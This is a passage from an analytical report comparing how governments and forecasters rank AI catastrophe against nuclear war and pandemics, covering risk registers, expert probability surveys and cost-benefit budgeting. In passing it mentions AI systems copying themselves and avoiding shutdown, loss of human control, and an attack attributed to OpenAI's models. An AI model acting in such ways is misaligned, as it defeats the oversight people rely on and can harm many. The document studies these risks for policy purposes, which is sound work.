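An open-ended scale is better suited to a hazard that could kill everyone, but analysts would still need to estimate how often an AI catastrophe happens, with no past cases to work from. Converting deaths into francs also requires a price for a life, which economists have argued about for decades.

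### The American law and the RAND assessment

The US Congress chose a much longer period of 30 years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, required the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risk over that period. The act defines *catastrophic* as serious harm to civilisation worldwide, without a fixed death toll, and *existential* as human extinction.

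The homeland security department gave the work to RAND, a research organisation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes.

| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise society or leave humans without power | "Deeply uncertain"; no number | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
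| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions killed directly and billions indirectly; possibly extinction | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemic | Mass illness and death; economic and social disruption | No number | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered germs |

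The one range it gives, for nuclear war, is too wide to use for ranking. Willis and colleagues could estimate the frequency of supereruptions (about one every 15,000 years) and of strikes by asteroids three kilometres across (about one every 10 million years) because rocks and craters record those events and human decisions don't change how often they happen. AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the three hazards in the 2023 statement, all depend heavily on what people do.

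The report's main chart plots the quality of the evidence against how far the harm would spread, and leaves out likelihood. It splits AI into two entries, one for AI's effects on existing risks and one for an "unaligned" general intelligence, meaning a highly capable system whose goals conflict with human ones. This split matches the dispute over whether AI is a separate hazard, and an official can accept one entry without the other.

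Willis and colleagues recommended making plans and strategies where enough evidence supports them, and funding research to reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. For AI, that means research comes first. That order makes sense for supervolcanoes, but AI could change a great deal before researchers have that evidence, and the law requires a new assessment only every ten years. AI was the only one of the six hazards for which they marked response and recovery "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. An official who wants parity by function would therefore struggle to say what an AI response agency should prepare for.

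### Where a scored grid misleads

In the British register, an event that kills 1,001 people and one that kills everyone in the country both get the top score for deaths. If the bands continued upward in the same fivefold steps, Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, would score 8, and the death of the whole population of about 69 million would score 11.

The entry threshold has a similar flaw, because it is the same however bad the event would be. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An event with a yearly chance just under 1 in 100,000 of killing everyone in Britain would cause almost 690 deaths a year on average, yet officials could leave it off the register. An event with a 1 percent yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would easily qualify,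 though it averages ten deaths a year.

Estimates near that threshold also deserve little trust. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

Price accepts the general objection that if tiny chances of enormous harm always counted, people could block anything with a frightening enough story. But Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

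Short assessment periods can hide a growing risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an event is 0.05 percent now and doubles every year. The total chance is 0.15 percent over two years, which scores 1; 1.5 percent over five years, which scores 3; and 43 percent over ten years, which scores 5. Officials would have to decide whether loss of control counts as malicious, because that determines the assessment period. In this example, that choice alone would move the score by two bands.

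Opinion surveys show the same effect. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) drew on the views of more than 1,300 experts. According to a summary by Atelier Horizons, they ranked harm from AI 30th in the short term and fifth over ten years, the biggest jump of any risk. The category is broad, so the ranking doesn't measure fear of extinction.

The British government now updates its assessment continuously, so officials can raise a score as the danger grows. But they may not have time to act. It took 17 years to get from the speech that proposed the IAEA to general inspections, so a warning two years ahead would be too late to build anything similar.

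The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox identified a more general problem in his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Hazards of very different sizes can fall in the same band, so a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. On the British grid, an event with a 5.1 percent chance of killing 210 people sits one likelihood column higher than an event with a 4.9 percent chance of killing 990, even though its expected toll is 11 deaths rather than 49. Cox showed that grids do worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe, which is common among disasters. Following the grid can then be worse than choosing at random.

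The cap on impact can reverse a ranking in the same way. In a hypothetical example, hazard P resembles a bad pandemic, and hazard Q is a much rarer catastrophe that kills nearly half the country. Each step on either scale is roughly a fivefold increase, so adding a hazard's two scores approximates multiplying likelihood by deaths.

| | Hazard P | Hazard Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 10% | 0.5% |
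| Likelihood score | 4 | 2 |
| Deaths | 100,000 | 30 million |
| Impact score with the cap | 5 | 5 |
| **Total with the cap** | **9** | **7** |
| Impact score without the cap | 7 | 11 |
| **Total without the cap** | **11** | **13** |
| Expected deaths over five years | 10,000 | 150,000 |

With the cap, P ranks first because it is more likely and both hazards have the same impact score. Without it, Q ranks first at a 0.5 percent chance, but P would have the higher expected toll if Q's chance were below about 1 in 3,000 over five years. Removing the cap would therefore not always put extinction first. The order would depend on a probability that RAND declined to estimate for AI.

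### What registers are for

Officials who run registers can fairly answer much of this by saying they didn't design them to divide budgets. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes how departments and local emergency planners use the British assessment to write response plans. The cap makes sense for that purpose. Hospitals and mortuaries need a plan for being overwhelmed, which might not differ much between 100,000 deaths and a million, and no response plan would help after extinction.

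The scenarios are also meant to represent a range of events with similar effects. According to the method guide, officials may leave out a risk because a more likely one would have much the same impact. They could reasonably leave out a pandemic started with an AI-designed virus for this reason, since hospitals would need similar beds, staff and protective equipment for a natural one. So the absence of an AI entry doesn't mean the government thinks the risk is small.

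This defence works for misuse but not for loss of control, where prevention matters most and no other entry covers the consequences. It also means that a register does not prove that spending on AI is too low or too high, so the missing score supports neither a minister who wants to spend less nor a campaigner who wants AI placed beside pandemics.

The government could still add an AI event to the grid for planning purposes. A larger version of the Hugging Face attack would be a sudden emergency, and responders would have familiar tasks, such as disconnecting networks, shutting down models and restoring services. Amodei's estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage covers the whole world, but if Britain bore 5 percent of it, the economic cost alone would score 4 or 5. Officials would find the likelihood much harder to score, because they would have only a few small incidents as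 evidence.

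## Ranking the hazards by expert probabilities

National risk registers do not score AI, and RAND declined to give it a probability in its assessment for the US government. Since 2020, however, philosophers, forecasters and AI scientists outside government have given percentage estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and some have done the same for nuclear war and pandemics.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss extinction odds of 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had written a widely read post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

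To rank AI, pandemics and nuclear war, an official needs estimates for all three from the same people, covering the same period and using the same definition of disaster. The two best-known sources of such estimates are several years old.

### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave his personal estimates for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent from nuclear war. Existential catastrophes include human extinction and also a collapse from which civilisation could never recover.

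McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that Ord's figure for AI already assumes people will work hard to prevent the catastrophe. The figure therefore understates the danger of doing nothing. A minister who used it as the baseline for a new safety programme would count some of the programme's benefit twice.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked many more people. It ran from June to October 2022, ending weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were specialists in the various hazards and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group, then in mixed teams, revising their numbers at each stage. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and for correctly predicting what other participants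 would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The organisers defined a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

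### What researchers have asked since

AI researchers have answered similar questions about their own field several times. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave an average 18 percent chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a later one with a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published researchers. Its *FAQ* reports a median of 5 percent for three of the survey's four questions about extinction or something similar, and 10 percent for the fourth. These surveys are dated too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, but this is a view about policy rather than a probability estimate.

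The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since studied the hazards one at a time. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, published in 2024, 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A 2025 study by the institute covered epidemics that people cause with the help of AI.

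The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, used the tournament's definition of catastrophe but asked about two possible futures. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

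*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of American security officials. Of the 111 respondents, who answered between 30 April and 15 July, 87 percent had worked for the US government. They gave a median 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They thought mass death was much less likely, so most evidently think people could lose control of AI without a catastrophe following. The survey ended the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's models.

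| Who answered | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dated** | | | | |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | About 3% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
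| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar | 5% (10% on one wording) | | |
| **Newer** | | | | |
| Nuclear specialists, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | | 5% | |
| Biology specialists, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000, per year | | | 0.3%, or 1.5% with capable AI |
| AI experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) | | |
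| US security officials, 2026 | Over 10 million deaths by 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more | | |

No newer source covers all three hazards in the same way, so a ranking still has to rely on the 2022 tournament.

### How the threshold changes the order

Superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of catastrophe, giving it almost twice the probability they gave AI. For extinction they ranked AI first, at five times the probability of nuclear war. Specialists ranked AI first for both, but ranked nuclear war second for catastrophe and third for extinction. Two officials who trust the same forecasters could therefore rank the hazards differently if one wants to prevent the deaths of hundreds of millions of people and the other wants to prevent the end of humanity.

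The order changes because forecasters expect many people to survive a nuclear war. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure implies that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. For specialists, the ratios are one in 15 and one in four. These ratios are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

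The gap between the hazards also depends on the deadline. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI one by 2030 (0.5 percent against 0.01 percent), but only about twice as likely by 2100. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *state* and *step* risks, which McAleese borrows, helps to explain this. Nuclear war is a state risk, which accumulates every year that the weapons exist. The danger from superhuman AI is a step risk, concentrated around the time when someone builds it, so a forecaster who expects that to happen after 2030 will see little risk before then.

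Pandemics rank higher when the death threshold is lower. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists the tournament's forecasts for pathogens that kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 4 percent for engineered pathogens and 3.6 percent for natural ones, while specialists put it at about 10 and 8 percent. Covid-19 would not have counted, because it killed well under 1 percent of the world's population.

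Some recent headlines use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, according to the University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers took part. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, so five such years would cost more than $100 billion without any deaths. These results may justify spending on AI safety, but they can't support a comparison with nuclear war.

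Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the tournament, gave AI a 2.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as the tournament defined it, compared with 4 percent for nuclear war and about 1.8 percent for engineered and natural pathogens together. These estimates are close enough that a government could reasonably treat the three hazards as similar in size, which supports the 2023 statement's placing of AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

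### Why the two groups stayed apart

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, though the organisers paid participants who persuaded others. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants have since blamed the format, which had them type messages to large teams of mostly anonymous people, often wait a week for a reply, and read hurried notes on unfamiliar subjects. Among the specialists, 51 percent dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters.

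Better discussion might not have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers concluding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected that learning whether this had happened would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

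In the tournament, the worried and the sceptical also gave mostly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions. They disagreed mainly about where to start. Sceptics tended to start from history, in which predictions of the end of the world have always failed, and to demand strong evidence before moving away from it. The worried started from the argument that something more capable than people might pursue goals that people don't share. Since both starting points lead to similar predictions for the next few years, events may not show who is right before the answer matters.

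### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and specialists 8.6 percent. On average across that and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent and specialists 24.6 percent.

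This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk. The 2026 panel thought a catastrophe five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow, and superforecasters would only have to double their estimate for AI to overtake nuclear war. But the settled questions don't show that specialists are better judges of risk. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. The more accurate forecasters also didn't share any particular view of the long-term danger.

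The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to prefer group medians to the odds a famous researcher gives in an interview. The next large batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

### Who chooses to answer

Forecasts also depend on who agrees to give them. About 42 percent of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect how the organisers recruited specialists. People who already think extinction is plausible are also more likely to spend months debating it.

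The survey of security officials has a similar weakness. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and personal suggestions, and warn that their sample may contain too many people who already see AI as important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the work. If everyone who didn't respond had put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, the share giving 10 percent or more would have fallen from 26 percent to about 8 percent. That assumption is extreme, but the non-respondents' actual views are unknown.

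Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is asked. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not their main concern. Someone can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening, so this result is consistent with the AI Impacts survey. But it shows that a median of 5 percent is not evidence that most researchers think about extinction very often.

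### Counting the same deaths twice

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk shows why an official can't simply add up the hazards. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most specialists didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests in 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

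If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, a 1.5 percent annual chance of one means an average of 1,500 deaths a year. A health ministry could fairly claim all 1,500, because it would have to deal with any epidemic. An AI agency could claim 1,200 of them, because the risk would be only 0.3 percent without AI. A finance ministry that added the two claims would get 2,700 deaths a year and think the danger almost twice as large as it is.

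A conditional split avoids this. The official first asks what the risk would be without AI's help, then asks how much AI adds:

yearly risk = 0.3% + q × 1.2%

Here q is the probability that AI has the dangerous ability. It was uncertain when the specialists answered, and is now close to 1.

| Expected deaths a year | Pandemics | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each body claims every epidemic it might prevent | 1,500 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
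| Conditional split | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The split prevents double counting but doesn't show which body should get the money. The 1,200 deaths depend on both a helpful model and a real virus, so either a safeguard on the model or a check on orders for synthetic DNA could prevent some of them. The specialists thought that using both measures would reduce the yearly risk to 0.4 percent, which would prevent 1,100 deaths on these assumptions. It would be just as misleading for the AI agency and the health ministry each to claim credit for all 1,100.

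The tournament may have the same problem. The specialists' medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to 23 percent, more than the 20 percent they gave for all causes together. Medians for separate causes don't have to sum to the median for all causes, and two catastrophes could happen in one century, but some specialists may also have counted an AI-designed virus under both AI and engineered pathogens.

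In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the total risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent if AI progresses rapidly, and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, the risk from AI was 2 percent, roughly 30 percent of the total, which implies a total of nearly 7 percent. The risk from everything else is about 5 percent in both cases, so almost all of the extra risk under rapid progress was attributed to AI, presumably including wars and epidemics that AI makes more likely. Some forecasters objected that AI was becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. On that view, AI's share depends on how widely people will use it as much as on how dangerous it is.

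AI may also reduce other risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development. McAleese argues that a superintelligent system with good goals could remove most other threats to humanity. A fair split would subtract these reductions from the hazards they affect, but it would also have to count the risk of building the system under AI.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a credible probability can come from past cases, as with car accidents, or from a tested theory, as with asteroid strikes. Extinction from AI has neither, so forecasters have only their own judgement, and a precise figure makes it look more scientific than it is.

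Checking forecasters' track records doesn't solve the problem, because a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. The usual scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If no catastrophe occurs, someone who said 1 percent scores 0.0001 and someone who said 5 percent scores 0.0025, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible score. The scores are nearly identical even though one estimate is five times the other. The tournament's designers knew about this difficulty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that feedback on accuracy would be slow and that stand-ins for long-run outcomes would be hard to find.

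The wording of a question can affect the estimate more than the choice of forecaster does. When the organisers asked members of the public to express the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but the organisers didn't give them the same test. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argued that the framing of the AI Impacts survey promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts replies that four differently worded questions gave similar answers, but all four asked about extinction or something close to it.

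Any budget treats the danger as large enough to justify that much money and no more, even if nobody writes down a probability. The usual reply is therefore that a government can't avoid using a number. But a budget alone doesn't show how likely the government thinks a catastrophe is, because it also depends on how much the spending would help and what it would protect. A minister who spends little on AI safety may think a catastrophe is likely but the available programmes are useless.

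Clancy's paper shows a better way to use uncertain forecasts, which is to work out how high the danger would have to be to change the decision. Clancy considers whether governments should speed up science if doing so brings forward the day when people can engineer deadly viruses. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, the benefits outweigh the harm unless the new danger raises yearly mortality by about 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million deaths a year at today's population. Both groups' forecasts are well below that, so the decision is the same whichever group is right, even though the specialists' estimate is 20 times the superforecasters'. Once the end of civilisation is included, the decision depends on which group is right, because the specialists' forecast of extinction is 140 times higher. It then also depends on how much the distant future is worth.

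An official can test AI spending in the same way, first with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction and then with the specialists' 3 percent. A cheap measure, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, may be worthwhile at either figure. An expensive one may be worthwhile only at the higher figure, in which case its supporters should have to explain why they trust the specialists.

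## Ranking the hazards with cost-benefit analysis

To set a budget, a finance ministry that accepts the specialists' 3 percent chance of extinction from AI also needs to know what the lives at risk are worth and how much spending would reduce the danger.

For the first input, American officials use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. This value is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The second input has no standard figure for any of the three hazards.

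### Jones's formula for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, modelled a person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on AI safety. The chance of extinction, d(x), falls as x rises. If extinction doesn't happen, the person lives out a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

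u(c) + (1 − d(x)) × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c. At the best x, one more dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption. If u′(c) is the satisfaction from that dollar and −d′(x) is the fall in risk that it buys, then u′(c) = −d′(x) × V. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives:

x / c = [−d′(x) × x / d(x)] × d(x) × [V / (c × u′(c))]

If s is the share of income spent on safety, the left side equals s / (1 − s). The first bracket is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The middle term is the risk, and the last bracket is the value of a life in years of consumption.

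Jones then put a cautious number on each. He took an effectiveness of 0.01, so that raising spending by a tenth would cut a 1 percent risk to 0.999 percent. He set the risk at 1 percent. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. So:

s / (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concluded that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be optimal, without counting anyone who isn't yet born.

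His fuller model lets the effectiveness of spending change as spending grows. The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, or almost $5 trillion a year in the United States, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

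| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Very effective spending lowers the bill as well as very ineffective spending, because the job is soon done.

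Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent and a share of that risk, from none to all, that spending could remove. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, and zero would come up more often if the inputs assumed that spending would likely remove very little of the risk.

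In the model, the best budget is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product is 0.3.

### The baseline costs more than it is worth

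Jones's large spending percentages fail a cost-benefit check that uses his own dollar values. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, at a GDP of $85,000 a head. It would lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The reason appears to be a mismatch of units. In the model, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but the model compares that spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. Ten years of consumption come to $560,000 per American, so the ratio should be about 18 instead of 180. With that change, the cautious calculation gives 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion. The test for spending nothing also loses its factor of ten, and its result for the baseline is 0.3, which means no spending.

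Jones's comparison with Covid-19 passes the check, because the United States lost roughly 4 percent of GDP only once, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. That loss was about $3,400 a person, while removing the whole risk would have been worth $30,000 a person. Jones and two colleagues had earlier estimated that Americans would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic.

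The baseline of zero follows from assuming that a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk, so it doesn't show that AI safety is a waste of money. On that assumption, the first $10 billion would remove about one part in 9,000 of the risk. Real budgets are far smaller than $10 billion, and the first researchers in a neglected field may achieve much more than the model implies.

### Counting only people alive today

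Philosophers often argue for reducing extinction risk for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that if the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't accept that, and many people don't share the premise.

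In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending than governments now do, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive today. They assume a risk per century of 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is at least 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, or five-ninths of a population of 9 billion. On these figures, each American has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

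Eliminating a 1 percent risk of death for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion at $10 million a life. That is more than a year's GDP, so the benefits are large even without counting future generations. But the risk estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war all come from Toby Ord, and they are high. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Ord's estimates also aren't quite comparable with each other, since those for AI and pandemics cover existential catastrophes while the one for nuclear war covers any full-scale war.

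Shulman and Thornley suggest a smaller role for people who do value the distant future, who could persuade their fellow citizens to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover.

### The equal-return rule

Parity by return requires the slope of expected deaths to be the same for every hazard that gets money. If Hᵢ(xᵢ) is the expected deaths from hazard i at a budget of xᵢ, and m is the number of deaths that one more dollar averts, then:

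−Hᵢ′(xᵢ) = m

A hazard should get nothing if even its first dollar would avert fewer than m deaths.

The rule becomes easier to use with Jones's measure of effectiveness, e. Raising spending on a hazard by 1 percent costs xᵢ/100 and averts eᵢHᵢ/100 deaths, so the equal-return budgets are:

xᵢ = eᵢ × Hᵢ / m

Budgets should therefore be proportional to effectiveness multiplied by expected deaths. The total budget determines m. A government that values a life at $10 million should keep spending on each hazard until the last $10 million averts one death, which gives xᵢ = eᵢ × Hᵢ × $10 million. In the invented country with $1,200 million for hazards A, B and C, the last $10 million spent on each averted ten deaths once the returns were equal. By this standard, that country should have spent ten times as much on each.

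### The three hazards compared

The table applies the rule to the United States. Expected deaths come from Shulman and Thornley's risk estimates, assuming everyone has the same chance of death. The current figures are the broad civilian counts for fiscal 2026. The effectiveness figures are assumptions, starting with Jones's 0.01 for every hazard.

| Hazard | Expected American deaths in ten years | Civilian spending now, per year | Best budget if e = 0.01 for all | If e = 0.05 for pandemics | If also e = 0.001 for AI |
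|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.0 million | $0.3bn | $20bn | $20bn | $2bn |
| Nuclear war | 970,000 | $2.65bn | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Engineered pandemics | 570,000 | $4.4bn | $6bn | $29bn | $29bn |

If money is equally effective against all three hazards, the ranking follows the size of the danger, so AI comes first and pandemics last. If money works five times as well against pandemics, they move to the top. If money also works a tenth as well against AI, AI falls to the bottom with a budget of $2 billion. Nuclear war would take first place if money worked slightly more than twice as well against it as against the other two.

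These changes in effectiveness are reasonable. In Jones's cases, effectiveness ranges from 0.058 to 0.70, a factor of 12, while the largest danger in the table is less than four times the smallest. Effectiveness is also the input people know least about.

The evidence is best for pandemics, though even there it is thin. The biology specialists thought that safeguards on models and checks on synthetic DNA could remove almost three-quarters of the yearly epidemic risk. They were guessing, but about specific measures. For AI, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, advise decision-makers to focus on the more promising kinds of measure that don't need the federal government. They think disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers could fix some shortcomings soon. Decision-makers still wouldn't know from this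 how much risk a given sum would remove.

Nuclear war is even harder to assess, because the result depends on whether deterrence works. If nuclear forces prevent war, the United States already spends about eight times the $10 billion in the table on prevention. If they don't, that spending could have no effect on the risk of war or could increase it.

AI ranks first in how far its best budget exceeds current government spending. Under the first set of assumptions, that ratio is almost 70 for AI, less than 4 for nuclear war and about 1.3 for pandemics. Even with an effectiveness of 0.001, the AI budget should rise about sevenfold. This gap is a better argument for more AI safety spending than the absolute size of the danger, but the argument would fail if spending had almost no effect.

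### Working backwards from the price

An official who doesn't know how well a programme would work can use break-even analysis to calculate how well it would have to work to be worth the money. According to Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, researchers have used this method to examine whether plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs could justify a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI.

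If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion research programme has to avert 1,000 expected American deaths to justify its cost. Using Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI risk, the programme would need to remove one part in 2,000 of the ten-year danger. If the tournament's extinction risk is spread evenly to 2100, the programme would need to remove one part in 1,300 of the ten-year danger on the specialists' estimate and one part in 170 on the superforecasters'.

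So a programme that removed 1 percent of the danger would pass a cost-benefit test using either group's estimate. The dispute between the groups therefore matters much less for a $10 billion programme than for one that costs a tenth of GDP.

Almost any serious proposal looks worthwhile under break-even analysis when the stakes are this high. To break even, a $10 billion programme would need to remove only one part in 970 of the danger from nuclear war, or one part in 570 of the danger from engineered pandemics. The analysis can show that a programme is better than doing nothing, but to rank three proposals for the same $10 billion, an official still has to estimate how well each would work.

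### Why large catastrophes need a joint decision

Cost-benefit analysis usually evaluates projects one at a time. A road is worth building if its benefits exceed its costs, whatever the government decides about a bridge elsewhere. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this approach fails for dangers large enough to change how rich a whole society is. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people with less to spend on averting the next. It also makes their future more secure, so averting the next is worth less to them.

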